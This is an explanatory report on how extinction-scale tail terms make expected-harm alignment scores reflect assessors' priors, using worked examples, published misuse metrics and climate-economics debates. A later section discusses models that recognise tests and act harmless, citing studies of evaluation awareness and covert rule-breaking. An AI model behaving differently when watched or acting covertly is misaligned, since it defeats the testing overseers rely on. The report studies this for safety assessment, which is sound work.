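# How catastrophic tail terms make expected-harm alignment scores reflect assessors' priors

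## What is an expected-harm alignment score?

An expected-harm alignment score rates an AI system by adding up the harms it could cause, each multiplied by its probability. If those harms include human extinction, even a very small probability of it can outweigh everything anyone has observed the system do. This report examines the claim that the score then depends mostly on the assessor's prior beliefs about extinction, and only a little on the system itself.

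Alignment here means the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend. A badly aligned system might delete files without being asked, deceive the people supervising it, or, in the worst case researchers discuss, take control away from humans altogether. An expected-harm score puts all such conduct on one scale, where lower is better.

### The sum and its two parts

The idea comes from safety engineering. In ISO/IEC Guide 51, the root of many international product-safety standards, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies that definition to AI. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them for each harm and add up the results:

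H = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Each p is the probability that the system causes a particular harm, and each s is the severity of that harm in a fixed unit, such as deaths, dollars or points on a scale. If a harm can happen more than once, p is instead its expected number of occurrences. The sum is meaningful only for a stated system and period, since a model used for a year has more chances to do damage than the same model used for a day.

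Some of these harms happen often enough for people to observe and count them: wrong medical advice, leaked passwords, deleted files. Their share of the sum is the bulk term, B. Extinction sits at the other end. Nobody has observed it, and its share is the tail term, pS, where p is now the probability that the system causes an extinction-scale harm and S is the severity of that harm. So:

H = B + pS

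Harms in between, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals, fit neither term neatly. The formula omits them because the argument depends on the two extremes. An assessor can estimate B by running the system and counting what goes wrong, but has nothing to count when estimating p.

### Why people want one number

Frequency alone is a poor guide to harm, because frequent trivial mistakes may do less damage than a rare terrible one. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a formula. Let ε be the share of tasks in a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) on which a model misbehaves, and suppose that the damage from each instance grows by a factor r every year as models become more capable. Expected harm after t years is then ε × rᵗ. If the rate of misbehaviour halved every year while the damage per instance tripled, the benchmark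 score would steadily improve, but expected harm would rise by half each year. Expected harm also has no upper limit, unlike the benchmark score, which cannot exceed 100%. The growth factor r is an assumption, but the point about frequency doesn't depend on its value.

Regulators and developers have more practical reasons to quantify harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the frequency of events that could start a chain towards harm, times the probability that the whole chain runs its course, times the size of the harm. It argues that numbers let people compare AI risks with one another and with better-studied risks in other industries. Numbers also let people set limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion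 flight hours, and no one could enforce such a rule if it described the acceptable risk only in words. Numbers also help to locate disagreement. A forecast that AI will cause a tenfold increase in cybercrime damages is much easier to check against the next year's figures than a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime.

A common scale is most clearly useful where companies describe the same danger in different terms. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber risk refers to additional expected harm at severe scale, while OpenAI's describes what a model is able to do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that one model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. The paper proposes translating both into dollars of expected harm per year. For each type of attack, the method multiplies the yearly number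 of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. It then adds up the differences across attack types.

The inputs are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their parameter values as "author-calibrated priors", to be replaced when better data are available. For biological weapons, they conclude that there is too little evidence to support a number.

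### Priors, evidence and assessors

An assessor is the person, panel or organisation that supplies the probabilities and severities in a score. The organisation may be the developer rating its own model. The prior is the assessor's probability before taking a given body of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds, connects the two. Murray and colleagues count Bayesian methods among the standard tools of risk modelling.

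A mechanic inspects a used car and wonders whether the gearbox is failing. In her experience, one in ten cars of this age has a failing gearbox, so her prior is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. On the test drive, the car grinds as it changes gear. She estimates that 60% of cars with a failing gearbox would make that noise, as would 10% of cars with a working one. The noise is six times as probable if the gearbox is failing, so the likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%.

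Her colleague has seen this make of car hold up well and starts from 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. He hears the same noise and accepts the same likelihood ratio, so his odds rise to 6 to 99, a little under 6%. Neither has reasoned badly, but their odds are still eleven times apart, as they were before the drive, because the evidence multiplied both by the same number.

More evidence would bring the two mechanics' estimates closer together. Five independent signs, each as strong a piece of evidence as the noise, would multiply both mechanics' odds by 6⁵, or 7,776, raising their probabilities to 99.9% and 98.7%. Their starting estimates would then hardly matter, though they still determine whether anyone buys the car when the only evidence is a single noise.

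### What published metrics calculate

Three research groups published harm scores of roughly this kind in 2026. All three assess misuse by looking at what a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, writes when someone asks it for help with something dangerous. Misuse is narrower than alignment as a whole, but the scores show what "expected harm" means in practice.

Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, object that safety tests treat every failure to refuse as equally dangerous. Very few people could act on instructions for a nuclear bomb, and almost anyone could act on advice for spreading a false rumour. Their formula takes this into account:

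Expected harm = severity × Pr(execution | model response)

The second factor is the probability that the user can carry out the plan once the model has answered. Chen and colleagues assume that this probability falls as the plan's cost rises, where cost includes expertise, equipment, time and legal risk. A language model graded the severity and cost of each request on short numerical scales, and human annotators checked a sample of the cost grades.

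The paper's main finding is that models refuse most reliably when the threat is least likely to be carried out. Among requests of medium severity, one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models complied with 34.4% of those in the category easiest to carry out and none in the hardest. Yet in two large collections of real chatbot conversations, the unsafe requests were overwhelmingly easy to carry out. A test that measures only severity would miss this pattern, which is a good argument for including probability in the score.

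Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, put 200 open-ended questions about chemistry and biology to 12 commercial models. A language model acting as judge graded each substantive answer from 0 to 100, according to how complete, practicable and novel it was and how easily someone could get hold of what it called for. The average grade is the conditional severity, H_cond. The non-compliance rate, RR, is the share of questions on which the model refused or returned nothing. The expected harm, EH, follows from the two:

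EH = (1 − RR) × H_cond

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every question with an average severity of 69.60, so its expected harm is also 69.60. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld an answer on 10.5% of the questions but wrote more dangerous content on the rest, with an average severity of 77.07, for an expected harm of 68.98. The scores nearly match although the models behave quite differently. Jin and colleagues warn that "equal expected harm is not equal risk", and they report frequency and severity together. They also do not combine their wider set of measurements into one overall score. They describe expected harm as rubric points per query, and it should not be read as a calibrated probability of real-world harm.

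Severity varied by less than 9 points across the 12 models, so the ranking by expected harm almost entirely followed the non-compliance rate, which testers could count (a rank correlation of −0.92, against −0.16 for severity). The scores still depended on a judgement about how to treat empty responses. Claude Opus 4.5 returned an empty response to 19.5% of the questions. If these count as safe, its expected harm is 58.27, the lowest of the twelve. If each counts as an answer of the model's usual severity, the figure rises to 73.02. Readers can see which convention was used and recalculate the score with the other.

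Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, wrote 2,400 hazardous questions across 12 disciplines and scored each answer as follows:

Score = H_q × R × (E + N) / 8

H_q is the hazard level of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it does not. E is how executable the answer is, and N is how much it adds to what the public can already find, both rated from 1 to 4. The formula contains no probability, but the average over many questions depends on how often the model refuses, because each refusal counts as zero. Deep research agents, which search the web and assemble reports by themselves, averaged 1.504, which is 32.3% higher than the 1.137 average for standard language models. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.597 as a plain model and 1.601 in its deep research version, while its refusal rate fell from 82.2% to 45.0%.

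### Points, dollars and deaths

All three scores are capped. The maximum is 100 for FUSE and 5 for SciHazard. It is also 5 for the score of Chen and colleagues, which multiplies a severity of at most 5 by a probability of at most 1. Their severity scale draws on a policy of the AI developer Anthropic that mentions risks to "the continued existence of humankind", but the top grade, for catastrophic harm, is only five times the grade for low harm. SciHazard bases its hazard level on how strictly regulators control the item asked about and how openly the question aims at a weapon, and does not count deaths. Requests to weaponise a critical software vulnerability and one of the most tightly controlled pathogens both get a 5.

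A ceiling of this kind keeps the tail term from noticeably affecting the result. If extinction is at the top of a five-point scale and has a probability of one in a million, pS is 0.000005 points, which is negligible next to the 0.367-point gap between agents and standard models in SciHazard. If severity is counted in deaths instead, the same probability contributes 8,000 expected deaths, since about eight billion people are alive, and that could easily be the largest term in the sum. The problem therefore arises only when an assessor measures severity in real units. A bounded scale avoids it by setting a limit in advance on how many times worse extinction can be than a minor harm.

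Regulators and risk modellers still tend to want real units. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk in terms of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues and Murray and colleagues both measure cyber harm in dollars, and their formulas don't cap the harm from a single event. Neither work calculates a term for extinction, but Murray and colleagues also intend their method for loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. An assessor who applied the method to those scenarios and counted deaths would have to choose a value for p.

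### The three premises

For the score to reflect mainly the assessor's prior, three things have to be true.

An expected-harm score reflects the assessor's prior only when the tail term dominates. For a single system, this means that the tail term, pS, is larger than the bulk term, B. For a ranking of two models, it means that their tail terms differ by more than their bulk terms, which can reverse the order that counting alone would give. When the tail term is small, the score follows what testers have counted, and the assessor's view of extinction makes no practical difference.

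Current evidence does little to determine p. Mechanics can learn how often a grinding noise meant trouble by opening gearboxes, but there is no comparable record of AI-caused extinctions. A test can still shift p through its likelihood ratio. If a dangerous system would pass the test almost as often as a safe one, that ratio is close to 1 and the posterior stays close to the prior. If someone devised tests with likelihood ratios far from 1, the prior would come to have little influence, as it did for the two mechanics after five signs.

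For the score to depend on who does the rating, assessors must also disagree about p. If they all held the same prior, the score would still depend on it, but any two panels with the same evidence would report the same figure. If two panels hold small priors a hundredfold apart, their tail terms for the same system will also differ about a hundredfold, even if they agree on B, on S and on how to read every test result.

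## When does one rare catastrophe decide the score?

Suppose that an assessor has to score two AI models, A and B, for one year of use. Both models and all their figures are invented. Over the year, testers count 100 deaths from model A and 1,000 from model B. For either model, S is 8 billion deaths. The scores are:

Model A: H = 100 + 8,000,000,000 × p

Model B: H = 1,000 + 8,000,000,000 × p

The tail term equals the bulk term when p = B / S, where B is the model's bulk term. This threshold is 100 divided by 8 billion, or one in 80 million, for model A and one in 8 million for model B. When p is above this dominance threshold, extinction contributes more to the score than all the counted harm.

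The threshold is very low. An assessor who is 99.9999% sure that model A won't cause extinction this year puts p at one in a million, which is 80 times the threshold.

### If both models have the same tail probability

An assessor with no reason to think that either model is more likely to cause extinction would give both the same p. The scores then depend on p as follows:

| Tail probability | Tail term (deaths) | Score of model A | Score of model B | B's score as a multiple of A's |
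|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| One in a billion | 8 | 108 | 1,008 | 9.3 |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 8,100 | 9,000 | 1.11 |
| One in a thousand | 8,000,000 | 8,000,100 | 8,001,000 | 1.0001 |

Model B kills ten times as many people as model A in every row, but by the last row both scores round to 8.00 million at three significant figures.

Adding the same tail term to both scores leaves the gap at 900 deaths, so the order never changes. Someone who only wants to choose the less harmful model can therefore ignore the tail, provided that p is the same for both. The tail matters more to a regulator who sets a maximum score. If the limit were 10,000 expected deaths, both models would pass if p were one in a million and fail if it were one in a thousand, regardless of what they had done in use.

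### If the tail probabilities differ

An assessor might well give the models different values of p. For example, Model A could be more capable, which might make it both less prone to everyday mistakes and more dangerous if it ever acted against people.

Model A gets the worse score when its tail term exceeds model B's by more than 900 deaths, the amount by which its bulk term is lower. The break-even difference in p is 900 divided by 8 billion, or about 1.1 in 10 million. If the assessor gives model B a p of one in a million and model A a p of 1.2 in a million, model A scores 9,700 and model B scores 9,000, so model A ranks as more harmful even though it killed a tenth as many people.

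The larger p is, the more precisely an assessor has to estimate it to avoid such a reversal. If model B's p is one in a billion, model A's has to be more than 113 times as high before the order changes, and an assessor would presumably need a definite reason to believe that. If model B's p is one in a million, model A's only has to be just over 11% higher. At one in a thousand, it only has to be about 0.011% higher, and nobody can estimate the probability of extinction that precisely. An assessor who thinks p is that large can rank the two models only by assuming that p is exactly the same for both or by claiming more precision than any evidence could support.

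### How sensitive the score is to p

Elasticity measures how strongly a result responds to one of its inputs. The elasticity of H with respect to p is the percentage by which H changes when p changes by 1%. Since H = B + pS, the score rises by S for each unit of p, and the elasticity is:

(dH/dp) × (p/H) = pS / (B + pS)

The right-hand side is the tail term divided by the whole score. An assessor can therefore measure a score's sensitivity to p by calculating the tail's share of it. For model A, this share is 7.4% when p is one in a billion, 98.8% at one in a million and more than 99.99% at one in a thousand. The remaining share is the score's elasticity with respect to the bulk term.

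Suppose the assessor sets p, the probability of extinction, at one in a million. If model A's developer halves the number of deaths the model causes each year, from 100 to 50, the score falls from 8,100 to 8,050. If the developer changes nothing and the assessor lowers p by 1%, the score falls further, to 8,020. A slight change in the assessor's estimate therefore improves the score more than preventing 50 deaths a year.

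### Splitting the variation between models and assessors

Elasticity measures how much a score would change if p changed. Several assessors must score the same models to show how much of the actual variation in scores comes from assessors. Their scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each assessor, and an analysis of variance separates the variation due to assessors from the rest.

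The method works best here on the logarithms of the scores, because otherwise the largest scores swamp the rest. It starts with the average of the whole table, then takes the average for each model across all assessors and the average for each assessor across all models. With y for the logarithm of a score:

Part due to models = number of assessors × sum of (model's average y − overall average y)²

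Part due to assessors = number of models × sum of (assessor's average y − overall average y)²

Whatever remains of the total squared variation is the interaction, which arises when the gap between models depends on who is scoring them.

Suppose three assessors score models A and B. The first chooses a p of one in a billion, the second one in a million and the third one in a thousand, which gives the scores in the table above. Assessors account for 97.7% of the variation in the log scores, models for 0.8% and the interaction between them for 1.5%. The interaction appears because the first assessor sees a ninefold gap between the models and the third sees almost none. Without logarithms, models would account for about 1.4 parts in 100 million of the variation.

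A different panel gives the opposite result. If the three assessors choose one, two and three in a billion, models account for 99.9% of the variation. The formula for H and the number of deaths are the same in both cases. The third assessor's p is three times the first's, but all three values are far enough below the dominance threshold that the disagreement makes little difference.

The split describes only one table, so it can mislead if the rows or columns are badly chosen. Almost any score will look objective if the assessors are like-minded. With two nearly identical models, even a good score will seem to depend on the assessor, because the models differ so little.

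### Why the spread of an estimate matters

So far each assessor has had a single value of p. In practice, an assessor might say that p is probably around one in a billion but could easily be ten times higher or lower. Expected harm then depends on the spread as well as the best guess.

Suppose an assessor thinks p is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a billion. The tail term is 8 million deaths in the first case and 8 in the second, so the expected number is about 4 million. This matches a p of about one in 2,000, the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities, which is the correct average to use because H rises in proportion to p. The geometric mean (the square root of their product) is one in a million, which gives 8,000 expected deaths, 500 times too low.

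For a smoother spread, people often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. Suppose that its standard deviation is one order of magnitude. The assessor then gives about a two-thirds chance that p lies between a tenth of the median and ten times the median, where the median is the value that p is equally likely to be above or below. With σ for the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, the mean is:

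mean = median × exp(σ² / 2)

A spread of one order of magnitude makes σ equal to 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, so the mean is about 14 times the median. At half an order of magnitude, the mean is about twice the median, and at one and a half it is about 390 times the median. High values raise the mean much more than low values reduce it, because p can't fall below zero. With a spread of one order of magnitude, half of the mean comes from the top 1% of the distribution, where p is more than 200 times the median. Half of the tail term therefore depends on the assessor's view of these extreme values, which is probably the least considered part of the estimate.

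Uncertainty about p can push a score past the dominance threshold. If an assessor is certain that p is one in a billion, model A's tail term is 8 deaths and its score is 108. If one in a billion is instead the assessor's median, with a spread of one order of magnitude, the tail term is 113 deaths and the score is 213. Extinction is then the larger term, although the assessor's best guess for p is still less than a twelfth of the threshold.

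Spread can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the assessor's median is one in 100 million for both models, but the assessor is certain of model B's value and unsure of model A's by one order of magnitude, perhaps because model A is new. Model A then scores about 1,233 and model B 1,080, so the assessor penalises model A for being unfamiliar.

### "Dissolving" AI Risk

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* uses real survey answers to show how much the choice of average can matter. It concerns the risk that an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what people can do, would permanently disempower humanity. This question is broader than the probability that one model causes extinction within a year, but the arithmetic is the same.

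Bates used a model that Joe Carlsmith published in 2021, which divides the path to catastrophe into six steps. In Bates's version, people have strong incentives to build and use AGI, and aligned systems are harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive. Nobody deliberately tells the AGI to cause a catastrophe, but it receives inputs that let it do a lot of damage. Its power then grows until it disempowers roughly all of humanity, which amounts to an existential catastrophe. Each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying all six gives the overall risk.

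Forty-two people with an interest in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, answered a survey about the steps. Bates then had a computer choose one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiply the answers and repeat the process 5,000 times. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have seen no sign of aliens.

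When probabilities are multiplied, one very low answer keeps the result low, however high the others are. Four steps at 60% followed by one at 10% give an overall risk of about 1.3%, and even a certain sixth step can't raise it. As a result, just over half of Bates's simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

The essay's headline figure is 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds across all the simulations. The same 42 people's answers also produce much higher figures:

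| How the answers are combined | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Mix answers at random, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |
| Mix answers at random, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.7% |
| Average the answers for each step, then multiply the six averages | 18.7% |
| Average the respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk | 23.2% |

If these figures went into an expected-harm score, the tail term would be more than 14 times as large with the last method as with the first.

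The essay won one of the $25,000 third prizes (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Open Philanthropy cautioned that its judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. In comments on the announcement, several readers objected to the averaging. Zach Stein-Perlman called the geometric mean of odds an irrelevant statistic and argued that the headline figure should have been 9.7%. Ted Sanders pointed out that a single answer of 0% would reduce the result to 0%. That couldn't happen with this survey because Bates had changed answers of 0% to 1% before the calculation, but the choice of 1% was a judgement that also affected the result.

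For an expected-harm score, Stein-Perlman is right if the simulations represent different worlds we might be living in, which is how Bates describes them. If 5% of those worlds have a risk of at least 50%, they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the expected risk, so a total of 1.6% is too low.

Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean of odds for combining different people's opinions. He argued that an arithmetic mean gives too much influence to anyone with a very high estimate. If one of ten experts gives such an estimate, the average will be at least a tenth of it, however low the other nine are. He also said that the geometric mean of odds has the best record in predicting complex events.

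In Model A, the rule for combining the panel's opinions can decide whether extinction dominates the score. Suppose that nine members of a panel put p at one in a billion and the tenth puts it at one in a thousand. With the arithmetic mean, the tail term is about 800,000 deaths. With the geometric mean of the odds, it is about 32 deaths, fewer than the 100 that people have counted. The panel has to choose the rule before it has a value for p. The forecasting record that Sevilla cites is a reason to prefer the geometric mean, but it comes from questions whose answers forecasters eventually learned, so it is weaker evidence for a panel whose members disagree a millionfold about something that has never happened.

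A panel could use both kinds of average, first merging its members' estimates with the geometric mean of odds and then taking the arithmetic mean over the remaining uncertainty. These steps are hard to separate in Bates's simulations, because the spread between worlds comes entirely from disagreement between people.

Sevilla thought the more serious fault was treating the six steps as independent. Someone who is optimistic about one step is often optimistic about the others, and mixing people's answers at random removes that correlation. In a simpler model with three steps, an optimist might answer 20% to each and a pessimist 80%. Their overall estimates would be 0.8% and 51.2%, which average 26%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average falls to 12.5%, because most of the mixtures combine optimism about one step with pessimism about another, which neither person believes.

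Bates concedes that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and that the results depend on a single model of how catastrophe might happen. Other assumptions about the steps can raise the estimate. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, comments on a different step-by-step model of AI existential risk, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. He argues that for someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another, the relationships between the model's layers make catastrophe more probable than it first appears.

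These objections don't affect the essay's separate point that a risk of about 10% could mean either that every plausible world is moderately dangerous or that most are safe and a few are terrible. Bates recommends finding out which kind of world we live in and preparing different plans for each. An expected-harm score can't help with that because it gives both situations the same score.

### Counting future generations

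All these thresholds are based on extinction killing 8 billion people. Extinction would also prevent later generations from being born, and some assessors would count that loss too. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether to define such a catastrophe by the loss of expected value or by the loss of potential. Under either definition, the loss could be far greater than the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

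Counting future people increases S and lowers every threshold in the same proportion. If an assessor counts a thousand future lives for each person now alive, S becomes 8 trillion. Extinction then dominates model A's score once p exceeds one in 80 billion, and a difference of about one in 9 billion between the models' tail probabilities can reverse their ranking. Two assessors who agree about p could still give scores that differ by a factor of a thousand because they disagree about whether unborn people count, which is a moral question that testing the models would not settle.

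### When a dominant tail is not a defect

A score can be right even when one rare event dominates it. Suppose someone scores the danger from objects falling from space, and an impact that would kill everyone has a one in 100 million chance of happening each year. This would add 80 expected deaths a year to the score, probably far more than small meteorites cause. The score would then correctly depend almost entirely on an event that nobody has ever witnessed.

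Astronomers can estimate the probability of a catastrophic asteroid impact by counting craters, tracking asteroids and calculating their orbits. Two assessors who disagreed about it could check the same records, and new observations would move their estimates towards the same figure. A score dominated by that probability would mainly reflect astronomers' findings.

The LessWrong post *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* argues that a probability of AI doom differs in kind from the probability that a bridge will collapse. Engineers have seen bridges collapse and know the forces involved. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* presents a table that puts the existential risk from unaligned AI at about one in ten, compared with one in 10,000 for natural pandemics, and describes the risk from asteroids and comets as relatively low. It allows that people can reasonably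 disagree about the numbers. Telescope observations can settle much of that disagreement for asteroids.

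## Why do clean test results not settle the tail probability?

Testing is the closest available substitute for observing an AI system's catastrophic risk directly. Developers and outside evaluators put a model through simulated tasks and watch what it does, and a test is clean if the harm they are looking for does not occur. Whether enough clean tests would persuade any two assessors that a model is safe, whatever they believed beforehand, depends on how a catastrophic failure would come about.

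### Failures that strike at random

Suppose that every simulated year of use carries the same unknown chance, q, that model A causes an extinction-scale harm, as if the model drew a lottery ticket each year. An assessor who doesn't know q can spread a prior over its possible values, and p is then the average of that spread. Statisticians often use a Beta distribution for this, written Beta(a, b), with a density proportional to:

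q^(a − 1) × (1 − q)^(b − 1)

Its average is a / (a + b), so it puts more weight on large values of q as a increases and on small values as b increases.

The probability of n clean years in a row is (1 − q)^n. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability, which adds n to the second exponent. The posterior is therefore Beta(a, b + n), and its average is:

p = a / (a + b + n)

Since b and n enter the formula in the same way, b acts like a number of clean tests that the assessor has already seen. Disagreement about b therefore fades as n grows, and after a million clean tests it hardly matters whether b was 1 or 1,000. But assessors who disagree about a will continue to disagree about p, because p stays almost exactly proportional to a however large n becomes.

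Take three invented assessors. Nadia sets a and b to 1, which makes every value of q from 0 to 1 equally likely. Tom sets a to 0.01 and b to 1. He thinks it about as likely as not that q is below one in 10³⁰, but he leaves a 4.5% chance that it is above 1%. Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that model A simply cannot cause extinction, and otherwise agrees with Nadia. Their tail terms, in expected deaths, are:

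| Assessor | Before testing | After a million clean years | After a million years with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 4 billion | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Tom | 79 million | 80 | 8,080 |
| Ruth | 2 billion | 0.008 | 16,000 |

The clean years reduce everyone's tail term enormously, but Nadia's goes from about 50 times as large as Tom's to 100 times as large. Model A has 100 counted deaths, so Nadia scores it at 8,100 and Tom at 180. Extinction makes up nearly all of Nadia's score and less than half of Tom's. Ruth's tail term started much closer to Nadia's than to Tom's, but ends at a millionth of Nadia's.

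A million clean years are strong evidence against any q much above one in a million, since a model with a higher q would probably have failed by then. They barely help distinguish between lower values. A model with a q of one in a billion and a model with a q of zero would both almost certainly produce a clean record, so the assessor has to rely on a prior to choose between them.

A single failure brings the three assessors' estimates much closer together than clean results do. It rules out Ruth's theory that the harm is impossible and leaves the estimates within a factor of two of one another. For extinction, however, the failure would have to happen in a simulation, because nobody would survive a real one to revise the score.

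Enough clean tests would make the disagreement unimportant. After 8 billion clean years, Nadia's tail term would be 1 death and Tom's 0.01. Their scores for model A would be 101 and 100.01, although their values of p would still differ a hundredfold. Statisticians can also turn a clean record into an upper limit on q without choosing a prior, and methods for estimating rare events can reduce the number of tests needed. But all of this assumes that the model is as likely to fail in a simulated year as in a real one.

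### Failures that tests do not trigger

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, so a car could pass any number of these tests and still pollute on the road.

A model is dangerous here if it would cause extinction within a year of release, and p is the probability that it is dangerous. If dangerous and safe models behave alike under test, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the posterior equals the prior. An assessor who started at one in a thousand stays there, however many tests of the same kind the model passes.

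The ratio can even be greater than 1. Suppose safe models sometimes make mistakes and pass 95% of the time, while a dangerous model that deliberately acts harmless passes 99.9% of the time. A clean result then raises the odds of danger by about 5%.

Most tests presumably do better than that. Let d be the probability that the tests would expose a dangerous model, and suppose that safe models always pass. Then:

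posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − d)

Suppose an assessor starts with a tail probability of one in a thousand and wants clean test results to lower it to one in 100 million, which would bring model A's tail term down to 80 deaths, below its 100 counted deaths. The tests would need a d of about 0.99999, so they could miss only one dangerous model in 100,000. To establish that by experiment with 95% confidence, testers would have to run the tests on about 300,000 models they knew to be dangerous and catch every one. They have no such collection, and although researchers can deliberately train models to misbehave, those models may be easier to catch than one that became dangerous by accident. The assessor therefore has to rely on judgment for d as well as p.

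Several weak tests can add up to a strong one. Five tests that each catch 90% of dangerous models would together have a d of 0.99999 if their misses were independent. But if 1% of dangerous models can recognise any test, those models will pass all five, and clean results can't reduce the odds that a model is dangerous by more than a factor of 100, however many tests are added. An assessor who starts at one in a thousand can't get below about one in 100,000, which leaves a tail term of 80,000 deaths. If only 0.01% of dangerous models can recognise any test, the tail term can fall to 800. Two assessors with the same prior and the same test results can therefore reach tail terms that differ by a factor of 100 because they disagree about how many dangerous models can recognise a test.

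Current models can to some extent tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which ones came from tests. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts in which an AI system took a series of actions than on ordinary chats.

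Recognising a test only reduces d if the model then behaves differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by one of them, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that it accounted for part of the apparent improvement.

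Neither work measures d, because neither studied a model that was dangerous in the sense used here. Together they make a d of 0.99999 hard to believe for tests that a model can recognise. They also give assessors a reason to discount a very low rate of misbehaviour under test, but they do not show by how much.

### An unknown spread of severities

An assessor might instead extrapolate from small harms to large ones. Testers see many minor incidents and a few serious ones, and the pattern might indicate how often an enormous one would occur. Economists have debated this kind of extrapolation in connection with climate change.

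The argument began with what Weitzman (2009) called the "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. His model concerns the growth of consumption, meaning what people have to live on after climate damage, over roughly two centuries. Growth varies around a known average, but nobody knows the spread, σ. Economists estimate σ from n observations, which Weitzman suggests thinking of as the findings of n studies, and from a prior proportional to σ^(−k), where a larger k expresses more confidence that the spread is small.

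If growth followed a bell curve and economists knew its standard deviation, σ, extreme outcomes would be extremely unlikely. But they don't, so they have to average over all possible values of σ, including a few large ones that make disaster much more likely. Averaging bell curves of different widths gives a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails.

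The probability of an extreme outcome is much higher when the spread is estimated than when it is known. On a bell curve with a known spread, an outcome ten standard deviations below average has a probability of about one in 10²³. If the spread is estimated from ten observations and a standard neutral prior, the probability of an outcome ten estimated standard deviations below average is about one in 1.3 million. With a hundred observations, it is about one in 20 quadrillion, still millions of times as high as the bell-curve figure.

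Far out in the tail, the distribution follows a power law with exponent n + k. More data therefore make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as the tail of a bell curve. Observations come mostly from the middle of the distribution, so economists learn mainly about that part.

The theorem also depends on an assumption about how bad disasters are. Weitzman used a standard economic formula in which the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. That value rises exponentially with the size of the disaster, while the disaster's probability falls only as a power law. The expected value of an extra unit is therefore infinite, which seems to imply that society should give up nearly everything to reduce the risk.

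He did not recommend that. He set a minimum level of consumption, D, based on how much society values its own survival. With λ for that value as a multiple of current consumption per person, and a typical degree of risk aversion:

D = 1 / (1 + λ)

A λ of 100 roughly matches estimates of the value of one person's life and puts the minimum at about 1% of current consumption, while a λ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1%. Under the theorem, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as λ rises, for any fixed number of observations.

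A finite λ gives a finite answer, but the answer depends heavily on λ. Weitzman calculates that, for a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, society should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption if λ is 1,000. The same formulas give 33% if λ is 100. Economists can also remove the infinity by choosing a prior that gives less probability to large values of σ, but the result then depends on that prior.

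### The replies of Nordhaus and Pindyck

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objected that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat and the disaster is infinitely bad. With a fat tail alone, the probabilities may still fall faster than the damage rises. He also thought that assuming infinite badness led to absurd advice. If humanity could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion, then according to the formula it should spend the money even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000.

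Nordhaus used building codes to distinguish degrees of dependence on the tail. Suppose engineers plan for the worst earthquake in a century and keep buildings 100 metres from a fault, then repeat the analysis for rarer and rarer earthquakes. Under what he calls weak tail dominance, the recommended distance eventually settles, so there is still a best policy, though the tail may matter a lot. Under strong tail dominance, the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, 400 metres, 1,000 metres and beyond, so there is no best policy.

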